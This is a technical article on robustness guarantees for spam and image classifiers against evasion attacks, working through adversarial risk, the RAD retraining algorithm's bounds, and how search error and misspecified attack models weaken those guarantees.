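# Robustness guarantees for classifiers when the evasion attack is only approximately known

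## Evasion attacks, adversarial risk and what it means to know an attack only approximately

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes using a rule learned from labelled examples. Spam filters, malware scanners and fraud detectors are classifiers, and the people whose messages, files or payments they block have good reason to evade them. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input after the classifier has been trained, to get that input misclassified. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data instead. Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces early instances to 1988 and to work from 2004 on linear spam filters.

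Defenders often simulate an attack by computing the edits an attacker would make, then train the classifier on the results. Under certain conditions this yields a robustness guarantee, a proved limit on the classifier's errors once attackers have responded to it. But the proof applies to the attack the defender computed. Real attackers may search harder, make edits the defender never considered, or have a different goal, and how much of the guarantee still holds depends on which of these differences is present.

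### A spam filter and its attackers

Research on spam evasion has mostly studied the good-word attack, in which the spammer pads a message with words typical of legitimate mail. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, cite an early finding by Lowd and Meek that a fairly small number of such words could get about half of the spam then being blocked past the filter. The DeepWordBug algorithm instead misspells words, altering a few characters in those that most influence the classifier. It cut classification accuracy on a collection of Enron emails from 99% to 40%.

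The notation comes from *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016). A vector $x$ describes each message, for instance with a 1 or a 0 for the presence or absence of each dictionary word. The label $y$ is $+1$ for a malicious message and $-1$ for a benign one. A classifier with parameters $\beta$ computes a score $f_\beta(x)$ and outputs its sign, $g_\beta(x)=\mathrm{sgn}(f_\beta(x))$, so a positive score means spam.

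Suppose a filter adds up word weights, and a spam message scores $+3$. The word "prize" adds 3.5 to the score. Adding "meeting" would subtract 2, and adding "agenda" would subtract 1.5. Neither word is enough alone, but with both the score falls to $-0.5$ and the message gets through.

A loss $l$ measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so its sum is the number of errors. This sum changes only in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly. Training instead minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the 0/1 loss. A common choice is the hinge loss, $\max\{0,\,1-y f_\beta(x)\}$, which is smooth except at a single kink. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this works for ordinary training because the surrogate is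 never below the 0/1 loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the errors. The edited spam message, with a score of $-0.5$, has a 0/1 loss of 1 and a hinge loss of 1.5.

An attack oracle is any procedure that takes a classifier $\beta$ and an input $x$ and returns the attacker's modified input, $\mathcal{O}(\beta,x)$. It can be an optimisation program or, as in one experiment by Li and colleagues, a statistical model of how human participants had edited spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter.

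The threat model is the set $S(x)$ of modified inputs that the defender assumes an attacker can produce from $x$. Security writers often use the term more broadly; NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and knowledge as well as capabilities. The budget $B$ is the largest cost or amount of change an attacker will accept, so the attacker considers only edits with $c(x',x)\le B$, where $c$ is the cost function. In work on images, the threat model is usually a ball around the original image under some distance measure, and the budget is its radius.

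The cost of an evasion is measured from the message the attacker started with. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) treats each malicious message in the training data as "ideal" for its sender, meaning the one the spammer would send if there were no filter. Each of these messages represents a separate attacker who wants to stay close to it. If no edit within the budget gets past the filter, the spammer sends the original.

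### Two forms of adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is the classifier's loss after the attacker has responded to it. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen write it, on the training data, as

$$\mathcal{L}_A(\beta;\mathcal{O})=\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1} l\big(g_\beta(x_i),-1\big)+\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1} l\big(g_\beta(\mathcal{O}(\beta,x_i)),+1\big)+\alpha\|\beta\|_p^p .$$

Benign messages keep their features because their senders are not trying to evade the classifier. The attacker's version replaces each malicious message. The last term is the usual penalty on large parameters. In their fuller treatment, Li and Vorobeychik compute the loss from the score $f$ instead of the label $g$, because a surrogate such as the hinge loss requires a score.

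Most work on neural networks uses a worst-case form instead. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define adversarial risk as an average over inputs of the largest loss in a neighbourhood of each, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives essentially the same definition under the name of robust risk. In the present notation it is

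$$R_{\max}(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} l\big(f_\beta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

This form has only the set $S(x)$, with no oracle or cost function. It makes the game zero-sum and usually lets the attacker alter every input, including benign ones.

Real attackers' goals are seldom the exact opposite of the classifier's. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from Brückner and Scheffer in which a fraudster wants to profit from phished account details, which is not simply the reverse of the filter's goal of sorting mail correctly. Li and Vorobeychik call the zero-sum assumption "overly conservative", especially with surrogate losses. Suppose the spammer in the toy example can add up to five words, and has three more harmless words available, worth $-1.5$ each. A spammer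 who wants to get through with as few added words as possible still stops at two, for a hinge loss of 1.5. The worst-case attacker adds all five, which lowers the score to $-5$ and raises the hinge loss to 6, although the filter makes the same single error in both cases.

The pessimism does provide a guarantee. If the oracle's outputs always lie in $S(x)$, the worst-case loss on a malicious message is at least the loss under the oracle, because a maximum over a set is no smaller than the value at any member. Keeping the worst-case loss low therefore also keeps the loss low against every attacker confined to that set, whatever their costs and aims.

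### Why the problem has two levels

In both forms the defender moves first. The filter is already running when the spammer starts to edit, so the spammer can react to it, and the defender has to choose $\beta$ while anticipating the reaction. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with a leader and a follower, and optimisation researchers call it a bilevel problem, because one optimisation sits inside another:

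$$\min_\beta\ \text{(defender's loss at } x'_1,x'_2,\dots)\quad\text{where each } x'_i \text{ is the attacker's best response to } \beta .$$

The nesting causes trouble because the attacker's response can change abruptly, which makes the defender's objective discontinuous even though the loss function is continuous. In the earlier filter with two harmless words and a budget of two, suppose the defender gradually weakens the weight on "agenda" from $-1.5$ towards zero. The padded message gets through until the weight reaches $-1$. Beyond that point no edit within the budget works, so the spammer sends the original message, which scores $+3$, and the hinge loss on that message drops from about 1 to 0 in one step.

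*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) describes the learner's problem in such games as NP-hard in general, even with quadratic losses, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Li and Vorobeychik's exact method, published in 2014, could handle only 10 to 30 features. Retraining, which adds computed attacks to the training data until no new ones appear, is attractive largely because it avoids solving the nested problem directly.

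Two edits may suit the spammer equally well but hurt the defender by different amounts, so knowing that the attacker chooses a best response is not enough to determine the defender's loss. Benfield and colleagues handle such ties pessimistically, assuming that the attacker picks whichever tied option is worst for the defender.

### Where an attack model goes wrong

Search error occurs when the defender models the attacker's goal and options correctly but fails to find the best attack. It is hard to avoid because finding the evading message that takes the attacker the least effort can be NP-hard even for a linear filter with yes-or-no word features, and for more complicated filters the defender has to rely on heuristics. For example, a filter might treat "account" and "statement" as slightly suspicious when either appears alone but as a sign of legitimate mail when they appear together. A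 program that tries one word at a time, and keeps only changes that lower the score, will reject both words and report that no attack exists, even though a spammer could evade the filter by adding both.

A search can also fail because it maximises the wrong function. Robey and colleagues point out that a surrogate loss lies above the error count, so minimising it helps a defender reduce errors, but maximising it misleads an attacker who wants to cause one. Suppose a classifier sorts mail into ten folders and is trained with the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right folder). One edit leaves the right folder at 11% and no other folder above 10%, so the message is still sorted correctly, with a loss of 2.2. Another edit puts the right folder at 49% and a wrong one at 51%, which causes an error with a loss of only 0.7. An attack program that maximises the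 loss selects the first edit, which is harmless.

The remaining approximations produce a misspecified attacker, a model whose options, costs or goals differ from the real attacker's. The defender may assume the wrong set of possible changes. If the simulated spammer can only add words, training never prepares the filter for "pr1ze", which removes 3.5 points from the toy message in a single edit. The edits that matter are not obvious in advance. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe tests by Ozkan and colleagues on older types of filter, where obfuscating words or breaking them up had limited effect, while adding or substituting words greatly reduced accuracy. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing detector in which real attackers cropped, masked or blurred images and used no optimisation.

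A defender who can list every possible edit may still misjudge the attacker's costs, and therefore which edits the attacker will make. A common cost function counts changed features. Replacing a word with a synonym then counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, even though it barely weakens the spammer's message. A defender who uses this count with a budget of one will conclude that a synonym swap exceeds the attacker's budget. Li and Vorobeychik designed a separate cost function for such substitutions.

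A wrong assumption about the attacker's goal can reverse a prediction about whether an attack succeeds. Li and Vorobeychik study one attacker who looks for the evading message with the smallest edit penalty, within a budget, and another who minimises $\min\{0,f(x')\}+c(x',x)$, trading the edit penalty $c(x',x)$ against how benign the result looks. Suppose each added word has a penalty of 1 in the toy filter with two harmless words. With a budget of two, the first kind of spammer adds both words and gets through. The second, facing the same filter with the same message and word penalty, leaves the message alone because the padded version scores $-0.5+2=1.5$ and the original scores 0.

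More computation, or more starting points for the search, can reduce search error, but neither can fix a misspecified attack model, such as one that allows only added words and so excludes altered spellings like "pr1ze". Misspecification can also exaggerate the danger. In the experiment with human participants, Li and colleagues found that people were much less effective at evading the filter than their optimisation program was.

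### Lower bounds from attacks, upper bounds from proofs

Since the exact maximum in $R_{\max}$ is usually out of reach, researchers run a particular attack $a$, which returns some $a(\beta,x,y)$ in $S(x)$, and measure

$$\hat R(\beta,a)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[l\big(f_\beta(a(\beta,x,y)),y\big)\big]\ \le\ R_{\max}(\beta).$$

The inequality holds for any attack that respects the threat model, however effective, again because no member of a set can exceed the maximum. A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on the risk, but very little can be concluded from a failed one. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), for example, text edits to spam messages mostly failed to evade an SMS filter with 98.75% accuracy on unaltered messages, and one edit made a message easier to detect. These results are evidence about those particular edits, and a better attack might be far more effective.

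Uesato and colleagues call the gap $R_{\max}-\hat R$ the model's obscurity to the attack, and it can be very large. One image-classification defence they tested had 75% accuracy under its original evaluation but 0% under a stronger attack of the same permitted size. Training a model to reduce $\hat R$ makes the gap more dangerous, because training can lower $\hat R$ either by removing the model's weaknesses or by making them harder for that attack to find.

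The inequality holds only for the worst-case form. When the oracle represents an attacker with a goal other than maximizing the classifier's loss, a poor search can overestimate or underestimate that loss. For example, if the real spammer adds two words and a poor simulation adds five, the simulated hinge loss is 6, while the true loss is 1.5.

A guarantee requires an upper bound on the risk, and failed attacks cannot provide one, however many there are. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) therefore separates empirical defences, which researchers assess by attacking them, from certified ones. A certificate proves that no allowed change to a given input alters the classifier's decision. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note that this guarantee holds whatever algorithm the attacker uses, but does not show that the decision is correct.

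Suppose a filter catches all of 1,000 unedited spam messages, an attack gets 120 of them through, and certificates cover 700. The worst-case error rate on these messages is then between 12% and 30%. The gap comes from the other 180 messages, which the attack failed to get through and the defender failed to certify. Both bounds are for the set $S(x)$ that the defender specified. If that set allows only added words but real spammers can also write "pr1ze", the worst-case error rate could exceed 30%. It is still at least 12%, provided spammers can add the words that the simulated attack added.

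## The retraining bound when the attack is computed exactly

Li and colleagues' retraining algorithm, RAD ("Retraining with ADversarial Examples"), works with any learning algorithm and any attack oracle. Its bound on adversarial risk holds if the oracle returns exactly what the real attacker would send. The proof is only a few lines long and shows which parts of the guarantee depend on that assumption.

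### The algorithm

RAD starts with the original training data and, for each malicious item $x_i$, an empty list $N_i$ of stored attacks. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Train a classifier $\beta$ on the original data plus all stored attacks, with the attacks labelled malicious.
2. For every malicious item $x_i$, run the oracle against this classifier to get $\mathcal{O}(\beta,x_i)$. The oracle always starts from the original item, never from a stored attack.
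3. Add the result to $N_i$ if it is new.
4. If step 3 added nothing for any item, stop and output $\beta$. Otherwise begin another round.

Suppose a filter counts the suspicious phrases in a message and flags it if the count is above a threshold. Three legitimate messages have counts of 2, 3 and 5, and one spam message has a count of 8. Training puts the threshold midway between the highest legitimate count and the lowest spam count, at 6.5. A spammer willing to remove up to two phrases gets the count down to 6 and evades the filter. RAD adds a message with a count of 6, labelled as spam, and retrains, which moves the threshold to 5.5. The spammer would now have to remove three phrases to evade the filter, so he sends the original message. The data already contain that message, so RAD stops.

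RAD must eventually stop if the oracle has finitely many possible outputs. Every round except the last adds at least one new item, so with $m$ malicious items and at most $K$ possible attacks on each, RAD runs for at most $mK+1$ rounds. That limit is usually too large to be useful in practice, since even 30 yes-or-no word features allow about a billion messages. Li and Vorobeychik report that RAD stopped after between 5 and 20 rounds.

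With continuous features, retraining may never stop. Suppose the filter's count is replaced by a score that can take any value, and the spammer can lower it by up to 3. The spammer lowers it only as far as the threshold, where the message counts as legitimate. The first attack lands at 6.5, and retraining moves the threshold to 5.75. The next attack lands there, the threshold moves to 5.375, and so on. The threshold keeps getting closer to 5, the highest legitimate score, and every attack is new. A defender can cap the number of rounds or stop once the parameters barely change, but the bound doesn't cover either case.

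### The bound and its proof

Let $\mathcal{L}_N^R(\beta)$ be the loss of a classifier $\beta$ on the enlarged data that RAD has when it stops:

$$\mathcal{L}_N^R(\beta)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1} l\big(f_\beta(x_i),-1\big)+\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\ \sum_{x\in\{x_i\}\cup N_i} l\big(f_\beta(x),+1\big)+\alpha\|\beta\|_p^p .$$

The adversarial risk $\mathcal{L}_A(\beta;\mathcal{O})$ includes only one version of each malicious item, the one the attacker sends in response to $\beta$, whereas the sum above includes the original and every stored attack. The optimal adversarial risk $\mathcal{L}_A^*(\mathcal{O})$ is the lowest value of $\mathcal{L}_A$ that any classifier of the chosen type can reach. Li and colleagues state in Proposition 3.1 of the revised version of their paper that $\mathcal{L}_A^*(\mathcal{O})\le\mathcal{L}_N^R(\beta)$ for every $\beta$.

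For the proof, let $\bar\beta$ be the classifier from the last round, and assume that training is exact, so that $\bar\beta$ minimises $\mathcal{L}_N^R$. Then for any $\beta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_N^R(\beta)\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}_N^R(\bar\beta)\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}_A(\bar\beta;\mathcal{O})\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}_A^*(\mathcal{O}).$$

The first inequality holds because $\bar\beta$ is the minimiser.

The second comes from comparing the two sums term by term. Both have the same benign terms and penalty. For a malicious item $x_i$, the adversarial risk has the single term $l(f_{\bar\beta}(\mathcal{O}(\bar\beta,x_i)),+1)$. RAD stopped because the oracle found nothing new against $\bar\beta$, so $\mathcal{O}(\bar\beta,x_i)$ is either $x_i$ itself or a member of $N_i$. So the same term appears in the inner sum of $\mathcal{L}_N^R(\bar\beta)$, along with other nonnegative terms.

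The third inequality holds because the minimum over all classifiers cannot exceed the value at one of them.

Exact training is a reasonable assumption for logistic regression or a linear support vector machine (SVM), because their training problems are convex. It is not reasonable for neural networks. Without it the first inequality can fail, but the other two still hold for whatever classifier $\hat\beta$ RAD returns, since they use only the fact that the oracle found nothing new against it:

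$$\mathcal{L}_A^*(\mathcal{O})\ \le\ \mathcal{L}_A(\hat\beta;\mathcal{O})\ \le\ \mathcal{L}_N^R(\hat\beta).$$

The right-hand inequality is more useful to a defender than the proposition itself, because it bounds the adversarial training loss of the classifier that RAD produced, rather than that of the best possible classifier, which the defender may not have. If the loss is the hinge loss, which is never below the 0/1 loss, the inequality also bounds the number of errors. For example, if the total hinge loss on the enlarged data is 40, the filter misclassifies at most 40 of the original training messages once the spammers have responded.

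In the listing above, which follows Li and Vorobeychik, RAD outputs the classifier that the oracle has just attacked. In a listing in the 2016 paper, RAD retrains once more after the check, on unchanged data. This is harmless unless training has a random element, in which case RAD could output a classifier that the oracle never attacked.

A defender with an exact oracle can measure the adversarial training loss of any finished classifier by running the oracle once on every malicious training item. This does not require RAD, whose advantage is in training. Each round of RAD is an ordinary training run on a fixed data set, and the loss it reduces in the last round is an upper bound on the adversarial loss of the resulting classifier.

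### When an exact attack is available

Li and colleagues call the result "extremely limited", mainly because exact oracles are rare. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, an overview of the field, describes the attacker's problem as non-convex for complex models such as deep networks. It lists the usual heuristics as gradient methods for continuous features and random local search for discrete ones.

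Linear classifiers with continuous features are the main exception. Take a score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ and an attacker who minimises $f(x')+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|x'-x\|^2$, where $\lambda$ sets how much edits cost. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$x'=x-\frac{w}{\lambda},$$

so each feature moves in proportion to its weight, and the score falls by $\|w\|^2/\lambda$. The solution is unique and takes almost no time to compute. If it still has a positive score, the oracle returns the original.

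This objective simplifies the earlier $\min\{0,f(x')\}+c(x',x)$, which gives the attacker no benefit from a lower score until the message gets through. Under the original objective, the spammer facing the two-word filter left the message alone. Under the simplified one, adding both words lowers the total from 3 to 1.5, so the simulated spammer adds them. Li and colleagues prove that if evading is worthwhile under the original objective, the simplified one also leads to an evasion. The simplification can therefore overcount errors but not miss any.

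The proof also requires the spammer to have a single, fixed response to each classifier. If two edits suit the spammer equally well and the oracle returns the one that hurts the defender less, the sum that RAD minimises may omit the larger loss. A strictly convex objective over continuous features rules out such ties, but they are common when the features are words.

### Other limits of the bound

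The loss must never be negative, or the extra terms could pull the sum below the adversarial risk. The usual losses all meet this condition. A more serious restriction is that $\mathcal{L}_A$ covers only the training data. Li and Vorobeychik describe it as a proxy for the expected risk on new messages, but the difference between the two can be large. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) cites an adversarially trained image classifier that reached about 96% accuracy on attacked training images but only 47% on attacked test images. That classifier was not trained with RAD, but RAD's proof does not rule out a gap of the same size.

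The bound can also be loose, because it counts attacks that the attacker would no longer send. In the phrase-counting filter, let the score be the count minus the final threshold of 5.5. The legitimate message with a count of 5 and the stored attack with a count of 6 each have a hinge loss of 0.5, so the total on the enlarged data is 1. But the spammer has gone back to sending the original message, which has no hinge loss, so the true adversarial loss is 0.5. Each round adds at most one attack per malicious item, so after 20 rounds the sum may include up to 20 versions of the same message.

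Stored attacks inflate the sum and give spam more weight in training, but Li and Vorobeychik warn that removing or reweighting them, for instance to restore the original balance of malicious and benign examples, loses the guarantee. In the phrase-counting filter, the attack with a count of 6 no longer works once the threshold is at 5.5. If the defender deletes that attack from the training data and retrains, the threshold returns to 6.5 and the attack succeeds again, so repeating the cycle makes no progress.

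Reweighting breaks the second inequality of the proof. Suppose RAD has ten versions of a message and the defender gives each a weight of one tenth. If the final classifier misses the version the attacker sends, with a hinge loss of 1.5, that version may add only 0.15 to the weighted total.

Replacing the original items with attacked versions is also unsafe, because an attacker who cannot evade the filter sends the original. A filter trained only on padded spam could learn to flag "prize" only when "meeting" and "agenda" appear beside it, and let the plain message through. Li and Vorobeychik criticize a method by Kurakin and colleagues for this, since it replaces original examples as it alternates between generating attacks and taking gradient steps. RAD can also use stochastic gradient descent, taking steps on newly added items until training converges, but it keeps the old items and checks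 for new attacks before it stops.

### A defender who underestimates the attacker

Now suppose the spammer can still remove two phrases, but the defender's oracle removes at most one. The oracle can only get the count down to 7, which is still above the initial threshold of 6.5, so it returns the original. RAD therefore finds nothing new in the first round, and training ends with the threshold at 6.5 and no errors reported, even though the real spammer can evade the filter by removing two phrases.

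In this case the bound on the returned classifier is wrong, because the reported error count is 0 and the true count is 1. Proposition 3.1 happens to hold, since a threshold of 5.5 would stop the spammer without flagging any legitimate mail, so the optimal adversarial risk is 0.

The proposition also fails against a stronger spammer. One who can remove four phrases can lower the count to 4, below the legitimate message's 5. Any threshold of 4 or more lets this spammer through, and any threshold below 4 flags the legitimate message. Every threshold therefore makes at least one error, but RAD with the one-phrase oracle still returns zero.

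RAD's output would not reveal the problem, because RAD also stops after one round with no errors when a classifier is robust from the start.

### Comparison with a direct optimiser

Proposition 3.1 does not limit how far RAD's classifier may fall short of the best one. To estimate this gap, Li and colleagues compared RAD with the Stackelberg game multi-adversary model (SMA), which tries to minimise adversarial risk directly. SMA applies to linear classifiers with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

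SMA turns the bilevel problem into a single mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program solves for the classifier's weights and the attackers' choices together. For each attacker and candidate attack, a yes-or-no variable records whether the attacker chooses it. When attackers want the lowest-cost evasion, the constraints force each choice to be the lowest-cost candidate that the classifier would let through. If that candidate is over the attacker's budget, the program uses the original message instead.

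Listing every possible attack would make the program far too large. SMA begins with a list of a few random attacks, solves the program, computes the attackers' responses to the resulting classifier, adds these to the list and solves again, until the list stops growing. RAD's loop is similar, but it adds up the losses on all the stored attacks, while SMA counts only the loss on the one each attacker would choose against the current classifier. Adding up all the losses makes each round much easier to solve but the objective looser.

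On Enron email with 30 binary features, Li and colleagues found that RAD and SMA performed almost identically, so the looseness of RAD's objective evidently did little harm in that test. It is less certain how close RAD came to the true optimum, because SMA as implemented is not fully exact. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, the 2014 paper that introduced SMA, Li and Vorobeychik grouped the malicious messages into 100 clusters, treated each cluster's average as one attacker, and computed the attackers' responses approximately. They describe the result as "locally optimal", meaning that a better solution may exist, but they found that 80 to 100 clusters were enough for near-optimal error rates.

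Thirty words is also a very small vocabulary for a spam filter. In the same 2014 paper, Li and Vorobeychik showed that using fewer features makes a classifier easier to evade, because the attacker can switch to substitutes that the filter ignores. The comparison therefore does not show how close RAD would come to an optimal classifier with a realistic vocabulary. RAD handles thousands of features, but SMA does not scale to that many, so it cannot provide the optimal classifier for such a test.

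### Larger tests on email and handwritten digits

In the larger tests, Li and colleagues compared retrained classifiers with ordinary versions of the same models. On Enron email with 2,000 word features, they tested naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier), logistic regression, an SVM and a three-layer neural network. The attacks greatly reduced the performance of the ordinary versions, and retraining made all four models substantially more robust. The neural network was the least robust of the four on this data.

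The experiments also used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In one test with several classes, the digits 1 and 4 represented malicious items, and the attacker wanted the classifier to read them as 2 or 7. After retraining, both an SVM and a three-layer network had near-perfect accuracy despite the attacks. The gain over the ordinary models was greatest when $\lambda$ was small, meaning the attacker cared little about how much the image changed.

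These results go further than the bound in that they come from test data. But the attacks were found by a local search that changes one feature at a time, with random restarts, and RAD used the same kind of search in training. The results are therefore good evidence of robustness to that search, but weaker evidence of robustness to an attacker who searches more thoroughly.

Retraining adds many malicious examples, so it could also have made the classifiers label too many benign instances as malicious. Li and colleagues tested for this on data without attacks. The retrained classifiers were never significantly less accurate than the ordinary ones, and some were more accurate, which the researchers attribute to better generalisation from the added examples.

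## The retraining bound when the attack search sometimes fails

For most classifiers, the defender has no exact method for finding the attacker's best edit and must rely on a search that will miss some attacks. Li and colleagues extend their bound to this case for attackers who weigh how benign a message looks against the cost of editing it. To account for missed attacks, the extended bound adds a term that grows with the search's failure rate. The formula is correct, but a defender seldom knows that rate.

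### The attacker's problem and an easier substitute

The attacker starts from a malicious item $x_i$ and solves

$$\min_x\ \min\{0,f(x)\}+c(x,x_i).$$

The cost $c$ is zero for an unedited message, positive for any other, and strictly convex. The cut-off at zero makes the whole objective non-convex even for a linear filter. With continuous features, small edits to a firmly blocked message add cost and gain nothing, so a search that moves in small steps never leaves the original.

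Li and colleagues therefore minimise the simplified objective from the previous section, $Q(x)=f(x)+c(x,x_i)$, which is never below the original one. Lemma 4.1 justifies this by showing that minimising $Q$ always finds an evasion when one is worth its cost, and that this evasion has the same total under the original objective.

To prove it, suppose the filter blocks $x_i$ and the attacker's best choice $x^*$ is an evasion that beats doing nothing. Doing nothing gives a total of 0, so the total at $x^*$ is negative. The score at $x^*$ is below zero, so the two objectives agree there and $Q(x^*)<0$. Let $\bar x$ be any minimiser of $Q$. Then

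$$Q(x^*)\ \le\ \min\{0,f(\bar x)\}+c(\bar x,x_i)\ \le\ Q(\bar x)\ \le\ Q(x^*).$$

The first inequality holds because $x^*$ is optimal for the original problem, the second because $\min\{0,f\}\le f$, and the third because $\bar x$ minimises $Q$. All four quantities are therefore equal, and $Q(\bar x)<0$. Since the cost cannot be negative, $f(\bar x)<0$, so $\bar x$ gets past the filter too.

The argument works for every minimiser of $Q$, so ties do not invalidate it if the defender only counts errors and the attacker strictly prefers evading to doing nothing. Ties can undermine Proposition 3.1.

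If $f$ is convex and the features are continuous, $Q$ is strictly convex. It then has at most one minimiser, which standard methods find in polynomial time, and when evasion is worthwhile this is exactly the attacker's best choice. When no evasion is worth its cost, such an oracle can still return an edit, although Li and colleagues say it returns the original item. An example is the linear filter with a quadratic edit cost from the previous section, where the best edit costs half as much as it takes off the score. If a message scores 3 and the edit takes off 4, the edited message scores $-1$ at a cost of 2. The real attacker leaves the message alone, because editing gives a total of 1 and doing nothing gives 0. The oracle returns the edit, because it compares 1 with the original score of 3. For this message the oracle predicts an evasion once the edit takes off more than 3, while the attacker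 evades only if it takes off more than 6, so the oracle errs on the safe side by predicting evasion too often.

### Coordinate greedy search and random restarts

Li and colleagues propose coordinate greedy search for neural networks, whose scores are not convex, and for word features, which are not continuous. The search picks a feature at random, changes it in whatever way lowers $Q$ most, and repeats until $Q$ stops improving. For a yes-or-no feature it tries both values, and for a continuous one it takes a small step against the gradient. If the final message still has a score of zero or more, the search returns the original message. The method needs only the classifier's score and the cost function, so it works with any model. When $f$ is convex and differentiable over continuous features, the search finds the exact optimum.

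The stopping rule doesn't work as printed. It compares the logarithms of successive values of $Q$, but $Q$ is negative at every evasion worth its cost, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. With discrete features, a defender can instead stop when no change to any single feature lowers $Q$.

A point where no single change helps may still be far from the best attack. This can happen with the earlier filter, which lowers a message's score for "account" and "statement" only when both appear. Suppose a message with neither word scores 2, adding one raises the score to 2.5, adding both lowers it to $-1$, and each added word costs 0.25. Then $Q$ is 2 with neither word, 2.75 with one and $-0.5$ with both, so a search that adds one word at a time stops at the original message.

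Random restarts address this by running the search from $L$ random points in feature space and keeping the result with the lowest $Q$. In the example, a search that starts with both words present is already at the best attack. A search that starts with one word present succeeds if the program first picks the missing word and adds it, but gets stuck if the program first picks the other word and removes it. Averaged over the four possible starting combinations, a single search succeeds half the time.

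A search's chance of success falls quickly if an evasion needs more words. Suppose it takes $k$ particular words together, and each added word raises $Q$ until the set is complete. A search then succeeds only if it starts with all $k$ words, or starts with all but one and happens to pick the missing word before any of the others. The probability is $2^{1-k}$, about 1 in 500 for ten words and 1 in 500,000 for twenty.

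Li and colleagues point out that repeated restarts will eventually find the best attack if the feature space is finite, or if the set of starting points that lead to it has positive volume. With $n$ yes-or-no features, the only general guarantee is that a random start is itself the best attack with probability $2^{-n}$, about one in a billion for 30 features. Li and Vorobeychik therefore acknowledge that convergence through restarts "can be exponentially slow".

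### How fast restarts reduce the failure rate

Let $p_L$ be the probability that the search with $L$ restarts returns a suboptimal attack. If one search succeeds with probability $q$ and the starting points are independent, all $L$ searches fail with probability

$$p_L=(1-q)^L .$$

For $q=0.3$, ten restarts give $p_L\approx 0.028$. To reduce the failure rate to a target $\alpha$, the defender needs $L=\lceil \ln\alpha/\ln(1-q)\rceil$ restarts. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (de Amorim, 2026) includes the same formula in its review of rules for restarting a clustering algorithm. With $q=0.01$ and a target of 0.01, the formula gives 459 restarts. At the same target, the evasion that needs ten particular words would take about 2,360 restarts, and the one that needs twenty would take 2.4 million.

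The success rate $q$ varies from message to message, and using its average makes the result too optimistic. Suppose $q$ is one third for 90% of messages and 0.001 for the rest, an average of 0.3. The formula with the average gives the same 0.028 for ten restarts, but the true average failure rate is 0.115. After 100 restarts it is still 0.09, because the search almost always succeeds on the easy messages by then but still fails on most of the hard ones. A plot of $p_L$ for these messages would drop steeply and then flatten out.

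The effort needed can vary a lot even within one kind of problem. De Amorim tested a stopping rule that adapts to the difficulty of each data set. Across 34 data sets, it stopped after between 6 and 40 restarts, and on 14 it reached 40, the maximum at that tolerance. A defender who uses one fixed $L$ for every message and every classifier is likely to waste effort on some and search too little on others.

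### Adding an allowance for missed attacks

Proposition 4.2 bounds the number of errors under the exact attack $\mathcal{O}$ when RAD has trained with the restarted search $\mathcal{O}_L$. Let $m$ be the number of malicious training items, $\hat\beta$ the classifier RAD returns, and $F$ the number of items on which the last round of searching returned a suboptimal attack. The subscript 01 marks an adversarial risk that uses the 0/1 loss. Then

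$$\mathcal{L}^*_{A,01}(\mathcal{O})\ \le\ \mathcal{L}_{A,01}(\hat\beta;\mathcal{O})\ \le\ \mathcal{L}_{A,01}(\hat\beta;\mathcal{O}_L)+F\ \le\ \mathcal{L}_N^R(\hat\beta)+F .$$

The first and last inequalities hold as in the exact case, provided the surrogate loss is never below the 0/1 loss. For the second, the two oracles give the same 0/1 loss whenever the search finds the best attack, and each failed search can hide at most one error. This step needs the 0/1 loss because, under the hinge loss, a single missed attack with a score of $-5$ would add 6. Lemma 4.1 then extends the result to attackers who solve the original problem, since minimising $Q$ exactly never undercounts their evasions.

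In the printed proofs, the first line has $\mathcal{O}_L$ on the left where the proposition has $\mathcal{O}$. With $\mathcal{O}_L$, the inequality would be Proposition 3.1 applied to the defender's own search, so it would need no allowance but would give no protection against an attacker who searches better.

It remains to limit $F$. Its expected value is $\mu=m\,p_L$, and a Chernoff bound limits how far a sum of independent yes-or-no variables is likely to exceed its mean. In the form given by Goemans and Orecchia (2014), in *Chernoff bounds, and some applications*, the probability of exceeding the mean by $t$ or more is

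$$\Pr[F\ge \mu+t]\ \le\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\mu+t}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen risk $p$ gives the quadratic $t^2-t\ln(1/p)-2\mu\ln(1/p)=0$. Its positive root, added to the mean, is the allowance in Proposition 4.2:

$$\delta(p)=m\,p_L+\frac{\ln(1/p)+\sqrt{\ln^2(1/p)+8\,m\,p_L\ln(1/p)}}{2}.$$

With probability at least $1-p$, the number of failures does not exceed $\delta(p)$.

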